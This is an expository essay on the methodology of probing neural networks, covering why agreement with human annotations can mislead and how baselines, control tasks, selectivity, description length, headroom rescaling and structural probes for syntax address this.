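# When agreement between model structure and human annotation misleads

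## What a match with human labels can and cannot show

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. Many networks learn from raw data alone. A language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words, and some vision models learn from photographs without captions or labels. Yet researchers keep finding organisation inside trained networks that resembles what people have marked by hand, such as parts of speech, parse trees, links between a word and its translation, and the outlines of objects. This organisation is called *emergent structure* when nobody labelled it or built it in for the purpose. Researchers compare it with *annotation*, or gold labels, as the reference answer. These are labels that people, or tools built on people's labels, have given to data.

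A close match between a network's structure and human labels sometimes means that the network has learned the concept the annotators had in mind. But the network may be tracking something that usually accompanies the concept, the measuring tool may produce much of the match, or the labels may have a quirk of their own. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how work between 2016 and 2019 built up a large catalogue of information present in language models. They add that what one may conclude from its presence still needs careful thought.

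### A small invented example

Suppose a linguist marks the subject noun in each of a thousand English sentences, such as "dog" in "The dog chased the cat". These marks are the annotation. An experimenter then runs the sentences through a language model and saves 500 *activations* for each noun. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally for a given input.

The experimenter then trains a *probe*, a small model that learns to predict an annotation from another model's activations. A linear probe, the simplest common kind, multiplies each of the 500 numbers by a weight and adds up the products. The noun with the highest total is the probe's answer. The experimenter fits these weights on 800 sentences, leaves the language model itself untouched, and checks the answers on the remaining 200. Suppose the probe picks the marked noun in 190 of them. That 95% is an *agreement score*,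 a term that covers any number measuring how closely a model's structure matches the annotation. (Some methods skip the probe and read structure directly from distances between activations or from other internal quantities. They end in an agreement score all the same.)

A score of 95% means little without something to compare it with. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, makes this point about an imaginary score of 87.8. In English the subject is usually the first noun in the sentence. If that holds for 190 of the 200 test sentences, the rule "pick the first noun", which contains no grammar, also scores 95%.

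"First noun" is a *correlate* of "subject", meaning a property that usually accompanies the human concept but is not the concept. In the sentence "In the garden the dog slept", the first noun is "garden" but the subject is "dog". A *separating test* consists of inputs on which the concept and a named correlate give different answers. On a few hundred such sentences, a model that tracks only position would score near zero, while a model that tracks subjects might score about as well as before. The ordinary test set had only ten such sentences. The position-tracking model got all ten wrong, and the subject-tracking model made ten mistakes across the whole set, so their total scores were equal.

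### Where a high score can come from

A probe may match human labels only because simple inputs already predict them. Researchers check for this by giving the probe less informative inputs than the model's activations, such as a fixed list of numbers for each word that ignores the rest of the sentence, or the activations of a network with random weights. According to Belinkov, probes decode a significant amount of information even from random networks, so a trained network's score needs to be compared with a random network's.

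The probe may also have learned the task itself, since it trains on labelled examples. Millière (2024) warns in *Language Models as Models of Language* that a powerful enough probe can recover a linguistic property from surface patterns or by memorising its training set, even if the model hasn't encoded the property in any interesting sense. A common check is a control task with random labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising.

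Correlates are harder to deal with because restricting the probe does not remove them. The probe may faithfully read out a structure that is really in the model, but that structure may still be "first noun" rather than the annotated property. A correlate can also be complex. The model may need a lot of computation to arrive at a property that matches the annotated one in all but rare cases.

The annotation may have a bias that the method shares. Suppose the linguist was tired and marked the first noun as the subject whenever a sentence looked difficult. Where those labels were wrong, a model that tracks position would score higher than one that tracks subjects. A test designed to separate the two models would have the same problem if the same linguist labeled it.

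In one study of chatbot conversations, the labels were entangled with the wording of the text. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's chat model, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. The labelled conversations were synthetic, written by language models playing users with a given attribute. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers only on the words and letter sequences of those conversations, and they reached 0.92 to 0.98. When Garg trained them on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90 for the three attributes that allowed the comparison, so the classifiers had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the data. The published accuracies cannot settle whether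 Llama-2-Chat forms a picture of its user, because the language models playing the users wrote those attributes into the text.

### Whether the model uses the structure

A probe can show what information is in a model's activations, but not whether the model uses it, because the experimenter trains the probe after the model is finished and the probe has no effect on the model. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so the property could not help with the task. Belinkov reports that probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

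Researchers can test whether a model uses a claimed structure through an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing the model's activations to see whether its output changes as the structure predicts. Millière describes evidence both for and against such use. Elazar and colleagues removed information about properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that easily decoded information did not always matter much to its predictions. Giulianelli and colleagues studied a language model that sometimes confused singular and plural verb forms. In those cases, they shifted the activations slightly so that a probe's output moved towards the correct form, singular or plural, and the model's choice of verb improved.

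Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a model's internals by the evidence they need. Their running example is refusal, when a chatbot declines to answer a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusals, this shows that refusal is decodable there, but not yet that the model represents it there. If changing those activations changes the refusal rate, researchers can claim an effect under the conditions tested, but they still can't call the layer *the* refusal mechanism or expect the effect to hold against new attacks.

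### What "tracks the concept" would mean

"Represents" and "tracks" are loose words. The most detailed attempt to make them precise for language models is Harding's (2023) *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which gives three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, relative to a task.

The criterion of *information* requires the activations to bear information about the property. Write Z for the property's label and h for the activations. The mutual information between them is

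I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once one has seen the activations. A probe's expected loss (its average penalty for putting too little probability on the right label) can never be smaller than H(Z | h). A probe with a low loss therefore guarantees that the mutual information is at least H(Z) minus that loss. This is the criterion that an agreement score speaks to.

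*Use* requires the system to rely on that information to do the task. The test is to reduce the information without changing anything else in the activations, and see whether the output gets worse. Changing nothing else is the difficult part. In Harding's example, the language model BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose this preference vanishes after an edit that reduces the activations' information about which nouns are singular. We can't conclude that BERT relies on number if the edit also scrambled its information about the sentence's grammatical structure. Harding therefore asks that probes for other properties give roughly the same results after the edit as before.

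The last criterion is *possible misrepresentation*, which means that the activations must be able, in principle, to represent the property incorrectly. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone proposes that it mistakenly represents "waltzes" as a verb. One can test this by editing the activations to indicate a noun, while changing nothing else. If the proposal is right, BERT should then rate the sentence as more acceptable.

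*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats this third requirement as redundant for its purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation by themselves explain neither success nor failure. The second paper also objects that defining representation relative to a task makes the resulting claims less general. The requirement still seems worth keeping for comparisons with human labels, because researchers then have to decide what would count as a mistake. For example, picking "garden" in "In the garden the dog slept" is an error if the model tracks subjects, but not if it tracks first nouns.

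An ordinary test set cannot distinguish these two models. If a correlate agrees with the concept on 95% of inputs, a model that tracks the correlate perfectly scores 95% against the concept's labels. Holding out test data does not help, because the held-out sentences come from the same source and the correlate matches the concept about as often in them. A score of 97% would show that the model is not using the first-noun rule alone, but a subtler correlate could agree with the labels 97% of the time.

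Interventions do not always solve this problem either. If two properties nearly always occur together, an edit that removes one may also remove the other. Harding accepts that in some such cases it is indeterminate which of the two the activations represent. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the data, even a method mathematically guaranteed to recover what varies will not recover them separately. Separating them requires finding or building inputs in which one changes without the other.

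### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Separating tests deal with correlates one at a time, and somebody has to think of the correlate first. A more general precaution is to place each score on a scale. The *floor* is the score that simple inputs or baselines can reach without the computation in question. The *ceiling* is the highest score that the available information, or the annotators' own consistency, allows. The distance between them is the *headroom*, and only there can a score show something about the model. Garg expresses a score as the share of the headroom it recovers:

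U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In the invented example, the first-noun rule sets the floor at 0.95. If the ceiling is 0.99, a probe that scores 0.95 has U = 0, and one that scores 0.97 has U = 0.5. A probe can also score below the floor, which makes U negative.

Garg's own examples mostly use R², the share of the variation in a numerical quantity that a set of predictions accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For a target T and restricted inputs O, the floor is

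1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

that is, one minus the fraction of T's variance that remains, on average, after one has seen O. The ceiling is the same expression with the full input in place of O. Where nobody can compute these exactly, one estimates them by training predictors on each set of inputs. Other researchers take the ceiling from human performance, from the best system built for the task, or from inter-annotator agreement, meaning how closely independent annotators of the same item match each other.

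Rescaling can greatly change how scores compare. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, on several datasets. The raw score was 0.81 on one dataset, where the floor was 0.60, and 0.57 on another, where the floor was 0.13. The model recovered similar shares of the headroom on the two datasets, 57% and 52%.

### A falling score under distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a change between the data on which someone found a match and the data on which they test it. Garg built a case in which a score collapses under such a shift, but it would be wrong to conclude, as people often do, that the model had only learned a correlate that held in the old data.

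The task was meta-analysis, the pooling of many studies of one effect. Each study reports an estimate and a sampling variance σ², which measures the noise in that estimate. The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that no study reports. The right weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²), so anyone pooling the studies has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. Garg trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the common effect from 32 estimates and their sampling variances. Garg then used a probe to read the logarithm of the summed weights, which depends on τ², from the activations. The floor was how well this quantity can be predicted from the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling was how well it can be predicted from the variances and estimates together. Garg could calculate both exactly, having generated the data.

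Then came the shift, to much noisier studies. The typical share of sampling noise in a study's total variance rose from 0.31 to 0.71. For the largest model the figures were:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score (R²) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The model's prediction error also rose twelvefold. But the shifted data contain much less information about τ², so no method could have scored above 0.47 on them. The probe recovered (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 of what was available before the shift and (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 after it, a difference within the variation between training runs. Someone who saw only the raw score and the error would therefore wrongly conclude that the representation had broken down.

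Subtracting a baseline would not have been enough to remove the appearance of damage. In a version with linear probes throughout, Garg measured how much the activations improve a prediction made from the sampling variances. That gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom for linear probes also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the ratio of gain to headroom stayed at 0.95.

Here headroom shrank because the evidence no longer revealed the hidden quantity, which lowered the ceiling. Headroom can also shrink when the target stops depending on the hidden quantity and the simple inputs are enough to predict it, which raises the floor. A raw score can then rise under a shift even though it is weaker evidence about the model.

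A drop in agreement with human labels on shifted data does not necessarily show that the model relied on a correlate. The drop counts against the model when the highest achievable agreement has not changed. A good separating test meets this condition, which unfamiliar data alone does not guarantee. For example, people easily find the subject of "In the garden the dog slept", so a model's failure to find it can't be attributed to an unclear input.

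The steady U describes only the information in the activations, not what the model did with it. After the shift, the largest model's error was about 2.1 times that of an ideal estimator given the true τ², up from 1.03 times before. Some of that gap is unavoidable for a model that never sees τ², but Garg did not calculate how much, so the model may also have used its information less well than before.

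### Place names and the map

The true floor is unknown for most published probes, but you can often get a useful estimate from the text alone. In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes could read the coordinates of named places from the activations of Llama-2, and took this as evidence that the model represents space. Garg tested how well the coordinates can be predicted from spelling, using counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. The table compares these floors with the published scores for the 7-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama-2.

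| Places | Floor from spelling | Published R² (7B / 70B) | U (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |

Spelling alone predicts location surprisingly well. The probes do much better than spelling for the world and the United States, but not for New York City, where the smaller model's score is below the floor set by spelling and the larger model's is within that floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Names in the city often contain a borough or a number, which gives away much of the location. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the larger model did better on New York and suggested that larger models might form city-level maps. The larger model might just as well be better at using the boroughs and numbers in the names.

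These values of U are approximate. Nobody knows how well a perfect reader would do, so Garg set the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive U. A better reader of spelling could raise the floor, which would lower U further.

A baseline can rule out only its own inputs as the explanation for a match. A model might encode which country a place is in, and a probe trained on real coordinates might construct a passable world map from that. A baseline built from spelling counts would not detect this. Gurnee and Tegmark raised a similar concern and tested it by withholding whole regions from the probe's training data. In New York, their probes placed locations in withheld boroughs only slightly better than chance.

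## Part-of-speech tags and the probe that learns the task

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling every word in a sentence as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. The usual annotation for English is the Penn Treebank, whose newspaper articles are labelled with 45 different tags. Probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, predict these tags with about 97% accuracy. But a rule that ignores the sentence and gives each word its most common tag already gets about 90%, because most words nearly always take the same tag.

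### Networks with random weights

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) measured how well probes do on an untrained network. They used LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. One pair of LSTMs, one reading forwards and the other backwards, had been trained on 63 million sentences to predict words. Other LSTMs kept their initial random weights. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of first-layer probes trained on all the tagged sentences or on a small share of them.

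| Share of tagged sentences | Commonest tag for each word | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.7 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.0 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

When trained on all the tagged sentences, a probe on the trained network beats the most-common-tag rule by 6.8 points, and a probe on the untrained network beats it by 3.9. The untrained network has learned nothing about English, but its random weights mix neighbouring words into each word's activations, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To check this explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify a nearby word, such as the one two places back, from a single word's activations. The untrained networks did better at this than any trained one. With only 1% of the sentences, the probe has too few examples to memorise these combinations,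 and its accuracy on the untrained network falls below that of the most-common-tag rule.

### Random tags for words

An untrained network shows what training adds to a score. It doesn't show how much the probe could have learned by itself from the trained network's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with the same frequencies as the real tags, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. Take the sentences "They run daily" and "The run ended". The random draw might go like this:

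| Word | Real tag | Random tag |
|---|---|---|
| They | pronoun | noun |
| run | verb | preposition |
| daily | adverb | noun |
| The | determiner | verb |
| run | noun | preposition |
| ended | verb | adjective |

The real tag of "run" depends on the sentence, while its random tag is always "preposition". To get the random tags right, a probe has to identify each word from the activations and memorise its tag. It can only guess the random tags of words that were missing from its training sentences, but it can often predict the real tag of a new word from the words around it.

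Predicting the random tags is the *control task*. Hewitt and Liang trained the same probe on both sets of tags and defined its *selectivity* as

selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags.

They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that pass the activations through one or more layers of hidden units and can therefore learn more complicated rules. These are the results for ELMo's first layer:

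| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes have almost the same accuracy on the real tags. But the large MLP can also learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. It may not have memorised the real tags, but it had the capacity to. Cutting it to 10 hidden units removed much of that capacity and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple. It did not improve the large MLP's selectivity, which went from 4.5 to 4.1.

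The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the annotation has a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" in the activations, so that the distinction came from the probe and not from ELMo.

### Which layer encodes the tags better?

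Several earlier studies had found that probes tag slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with selectivity, and added an untrained network that received ELMo's own word vectors as input. With linear probes they found:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
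| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer are less accurate than probes on the first and hardly more accurate than probes on a network with random weights, but they are clearly more selective than both. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because a word's identity is a strong clue to its tag, and probes can read it more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the input. A probe on the second layer has less of this clue, so it must get its accuracy from something else that ELMo has computed.

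They offer this as an alternative hypothesis, and the results support no more than that. Selectivity can rise because real tags become easier to read or because words become harder to recognise. From the first layer to the second, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 points on random tags. The second layer is therefore more selective only because words are harder to recognise from it.

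### The sentence already contains the tags

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. Write S for a sentence, R for the activations a network computes from it, and T for the tags. Processing data can lose information but never add any, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

The activations can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, which is very likely when activations are long lists of real numbers, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from the activations, so they can't contain less information either. This argument also applies to an untrained network, so Harding's criterion of information is very easy to meet on its own.

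The objection also affects the choice of probe. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter lower bound on the mutual information, so the most accurate probe available is the best one for estimating information, however complex it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the control task. It gives each word a single random tag, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best possible method for the task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from training and guesses the most common tag for new words, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours ones that are bad at memorising. The researchers see no reason to penalise memorising, since people also learn words that way. On the mistakes with proper nouns, they point out that the MLP was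 more accurate overall, so the simpler probe was more misleading.

Their own results are hard to explain by information alone, however. They compared BERT's activations with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of the sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits beforehand, 0.39 bits given fastText and 0.23 given BERT. In Turkish, fastText left 0.23 bits and BERT left 0.36, and BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five of eleven languages. By their own argument, BERT can't contain less information than fastText, because its activations determine which word it was reading. The probes had too little data to extract all of that information.

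The difference between representations, then, is how easily a probe can extract the information. An encrypted text contains the same information as the original, but it is of little use to a reader without the key. Pimentel and colleagues accept that measuring ease of extraction is a sensible goal for probing. They call for a rigorous definition of ease but do not attempt one.

### Counting bits

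*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction in bits. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending one of 45 possible tags takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. A probe can lower this. If it gives the correct tag a probability of p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9.

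Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so the two of them train identical copies as they go. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without help. Both train a probe on those and use it for the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the tags. The total cost is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where K is the number of different tags, t₁ is the size of the first block, and the sum runs over all later words. For each word, xᵢ is its activations, yᵢ is its correct tag, and p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. The total is small only if the probe becomes accurate after few examples.

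Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The word layer is ELMo's input layer, which does not use the rest of the sentence.

| Layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Thousands of bits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Word layer | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word layer, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity is negative. But the random tags take far more bits to encode, because the probe needs many more examples to learn them. Across ten probe sizes on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. A second version of the method includes the probe's size in the description length and removes units the probe doesn't need.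 With this version, the probe on the first layer kept 55 and 35 hidden units for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Description length puts ELMo's first layer ahead of the second, at 96 thousand bits to 115 thousand, whereas selectivity had put the second ahead. Most of this disagreement arises because selectivity subtracts the control. Taking the difference between the control and tagging description lengths also puts the second layer ahead, at 602 thousand bits to 419 thousand. The unsubtracted figure seems the better guide to which layer makes the tags easier to read, because the difficulty of recognising words has no bearing on that question.

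The same measure separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. On another set of tagged sentences, probes reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% when Voita and Titov replaced the weights above the word layer with random ones. The description length was 192 thousand bits with the trained weights and 294 thousand with the random ones, compared with 462 thousand for the word layer alone. Even random mixing of neighbouring words therefore makes tags much easier to learn, and training makes them easier still.

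### Control tasks on newer models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) ran control tasks on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. Linear probes predicted a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, at every depth, with accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 and selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 in English. Probes for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") also scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers, but their selectivity was near zero. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations explain most of that accuracy. A simpler explanation may be that a word almost always has only one dictionary form, so the real task is itself close to a lookup table and the control task can hardly be much harder. Selectivity would then probably be low whatever the models had learned.

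The opposite problem arises when the real task depends heavily on context. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) followed two Pythia language models through training. One probe predicted how far a word is from the word it grammatically depends on. Its selectivity was negative throughout training, even though it steadily improved. The real labels depended on the sentence, while the random ones depended only on the word, which is easy to read from the activations. A negative value therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

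Some recent papers use "selectivity" for a weaker comparison, shuffling the labels across examples instead of giving each word a fixed label. In *Where meaning lives* (2026), probes predict psycholinguistic features of 4,000 words. Memorising shuffled labels doesn't help a probe predict the labels of new words, and R² with shuffled labels was between −0.58 and −0.01. Subtracting such a score from the probe's R² on the real labels shows little more than that the probe beats chance, and because the score is negative, the result is higher than the R² itself.

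### A correlate can pass the control

ELMo's linear probe reached only 71.2% accuracy on random tags, so learning arbitrary pairs of words and tags can't explain its 97.2% on the real ones. But a control task can't rule out that the probe reads something in the activations that only correlates with part of speech.

One such correlate is a word's most common tag. Language models tend to give similar activations to words that people use in similar ways, so a probe could detect that a word is usually a verb without memorising anything about that particular word. It would score about 90% on the real tags and do badly on the random ones, so it would look highly selective. But it would ignore the rest of the sentence, and if "run" is usually a verb, it would mislabel "run" in "The run ended". Testing on sentences where words take an unusual tag would distinguish this probe from one that detects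 a word's part of speech in context. ELMo's probe scores above 90%, so this correlate can't fully explain its accuracy.

Barez and colleagues therefore overstate what high selectivity shows when they write that it indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". *Where meaning lives* warns that probes may exploit correlated properties of words, but its remedy, shuffling the labels, doesn't address this. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and those properties, so a probe that relies on one of them fails on the shuffled labels too.

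Researchers can control for a correlate once they have identified it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run of the model. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between label and position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so position alone can't explain their performance. The average difference was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

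### Decodable but not needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which one property was constant. In one version of the data every main verb was in the past tense, in another every subject was singular, and in a third every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary data.

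They then probed all the networks for tense and number, using separate sentences in which these did vary. The words that carried the answer in the test sentences did not appear in the training sentences, so memorising words could not help the probe. The table shows the probe's accuracy on one type of network, compared with 50% for chance.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
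|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%. That is still above chance, and accuracy was again nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

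Their automatic method for finding past-tense sentences agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only about 89% of the time, so some variation in tense may have remained. An artificial task avoids this problem by having networks decide whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, "a" or "b". Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" further along in a random half of the strings, where it was irrelevant to the answer. Probes still detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Their accuracy was lower for smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity are more likely to encode details they don't need.

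## Dependency trees read from language models

Linguists often use a *dependency tree* to describe how the words in a sentence connect. Every word except one, the *root*, attaches to another word, its *head*, which it modifies or completes. In "The dog chased the cat", each "the" attaches to the noun after it, and both nouns attach to "chased", the root. The links between words are the tree's *edges*, and the *tree distance* between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. "Dog" and "cat" are at distance 2 because the path runs through "chased".

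Neighbouring words can be far apart in the tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019), an introduction to the method described below, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four edges from it in the tree. "Chef" is only one edge from "was", although five words come between them. Anyone who went only by how close the words are in the sentence would conclude that the store was out of food.

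### The structural probe

Nobody shows a language model such trees in training. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the activations contain them anyway, in a specific geometric form. Their probe is a matrix B that turns each word's activations h into a new list of numbers, Bh. The squared distance between words i and j is then

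d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ)),

which means subtracting one list from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. Training looks for the B that minimises

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d_T(i, j) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |,

where s runs over the annotated sentences, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, and d_T is the tree distance. One B has to work for all sentences.

Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice. A likely reason is that squared distances can match tree distances exactly. If each edge of a tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the other steps, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of edges between them. For "Dogs chase cats", one can put "chase" at (0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 1). The squared distance from "dogs" to "cats" is 1 + 1 = 2, which is their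 tree distance. Ordinary distances cannot match the tree exactly if any word has three or more neighbours.

The last step turns distances into a tree. The *minimum spanning tree* is the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. To find it, one goes through the pairs from nearest to farthest and links each pair unless a path already connects them. Suppose a probe gives these distances for "The dog chased the cat", with all other pairs farther apart:

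| Pair | Tree distance | Probe's squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| the – dog | 1 | 0.9 |
| the – cat | 1 | 1.0 |
| dog – chased | 1 | 1.2 |
| chased – the (before "cat") | 2 | 1.4 |
| chased – cat | 1 | 1.6 |
| dog – cat | 2 | 2.1 |

The first four pairs connect all five words, so the procedure stops there. The resulting tree contains three of the four annotated edges, but it links "chased" to "the" instead of to "cat". The *undirected unlabelled attachment score* (UUAS) is the percentage of annotated edges that the probe's tree contains, here 75%. It ignores which of two linked words is the head and the kind of link, such as subject or object. The probe's tree links each word to the next, so scoring 75% required no grammar.

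Hewitt and Manning fitted the probe to newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. The table also gives the rank correlation between the predicted and true distances, which is 1 if both put the distances in the same order.

| Source of the distances | UUAS | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word layer | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Word layer, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
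| Word layer plus an untrained network | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The untrained network is the same size as ELMo's first layer, so training accounts for 17.2 points of ELMo's score. ELMo closes 43% of the gap between the untrained network's 59.8 and a perfect 100, and BERT-large closes 56%. The probe evidently can't construct a tree from the words alone, since it does very badly on ELMo's word layer. It also needs only a small part of the activations. ELMo and BERT-large have 1,024 numbers per word, but limiting Bh to 64 or 128 did not reduce accuracy.

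A second probe uses the squared length of Bh to predict each word's depth, meaning its distance from the root. On BERT-large's layer 16, it identified the sentence's root 90.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% on the untrained network.

These baselines show that training matters, but not what the trained activations contribute. Words linked in the tree also tend to be close together in the sentence and to have meanings that often go together, as with "dog" and "chased".

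### Sentences made of invented words

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tried to remove the clues that word meanings give about sentence structure. They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of another annotated collection, the English Web Treebank, with pronounceable nonsense words. Each replacement kept the original word's grammatical category and regular ending, so "The dog chases the cats" might become "The plim frinks the drales", with the same annotated tree.

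They trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions. The structural probe was scored by distance correlation. The perceptron probe computes distances in the same way but is trained directly to find the right spanning tree, and it was scored by UUAS. The models were the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

With the perceptron probe, the three models lost 15.4 UUAS points on average, but BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that uses only each word and its position. For the structural probe, the baseline always gives the most common tree for a sentence of that length, regardless of the words, so its score is the same on both versions. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017 (77%). GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly less than the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

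The percentages are large partly because the leads were small to begin with. BERT's distance correlation fell by only 0.041. A rule that ignores the words already does well on this measure, which is a reason not to infer much from a high score. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell add that short sentences have few possible undirected, unlabelled trees. A five-word sentence has 125, compared with about a billion when the trees also include directions and 36 kinds of link.

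The drop shows that the probes use word meaning. It doesn't show that the models lack syntax, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't claim that it does. The probes' training data included no activations for invented words, and a probe trained on sentences containing them might do better. The researchers recommend that experiment but did not have enough pseudowords to run it.

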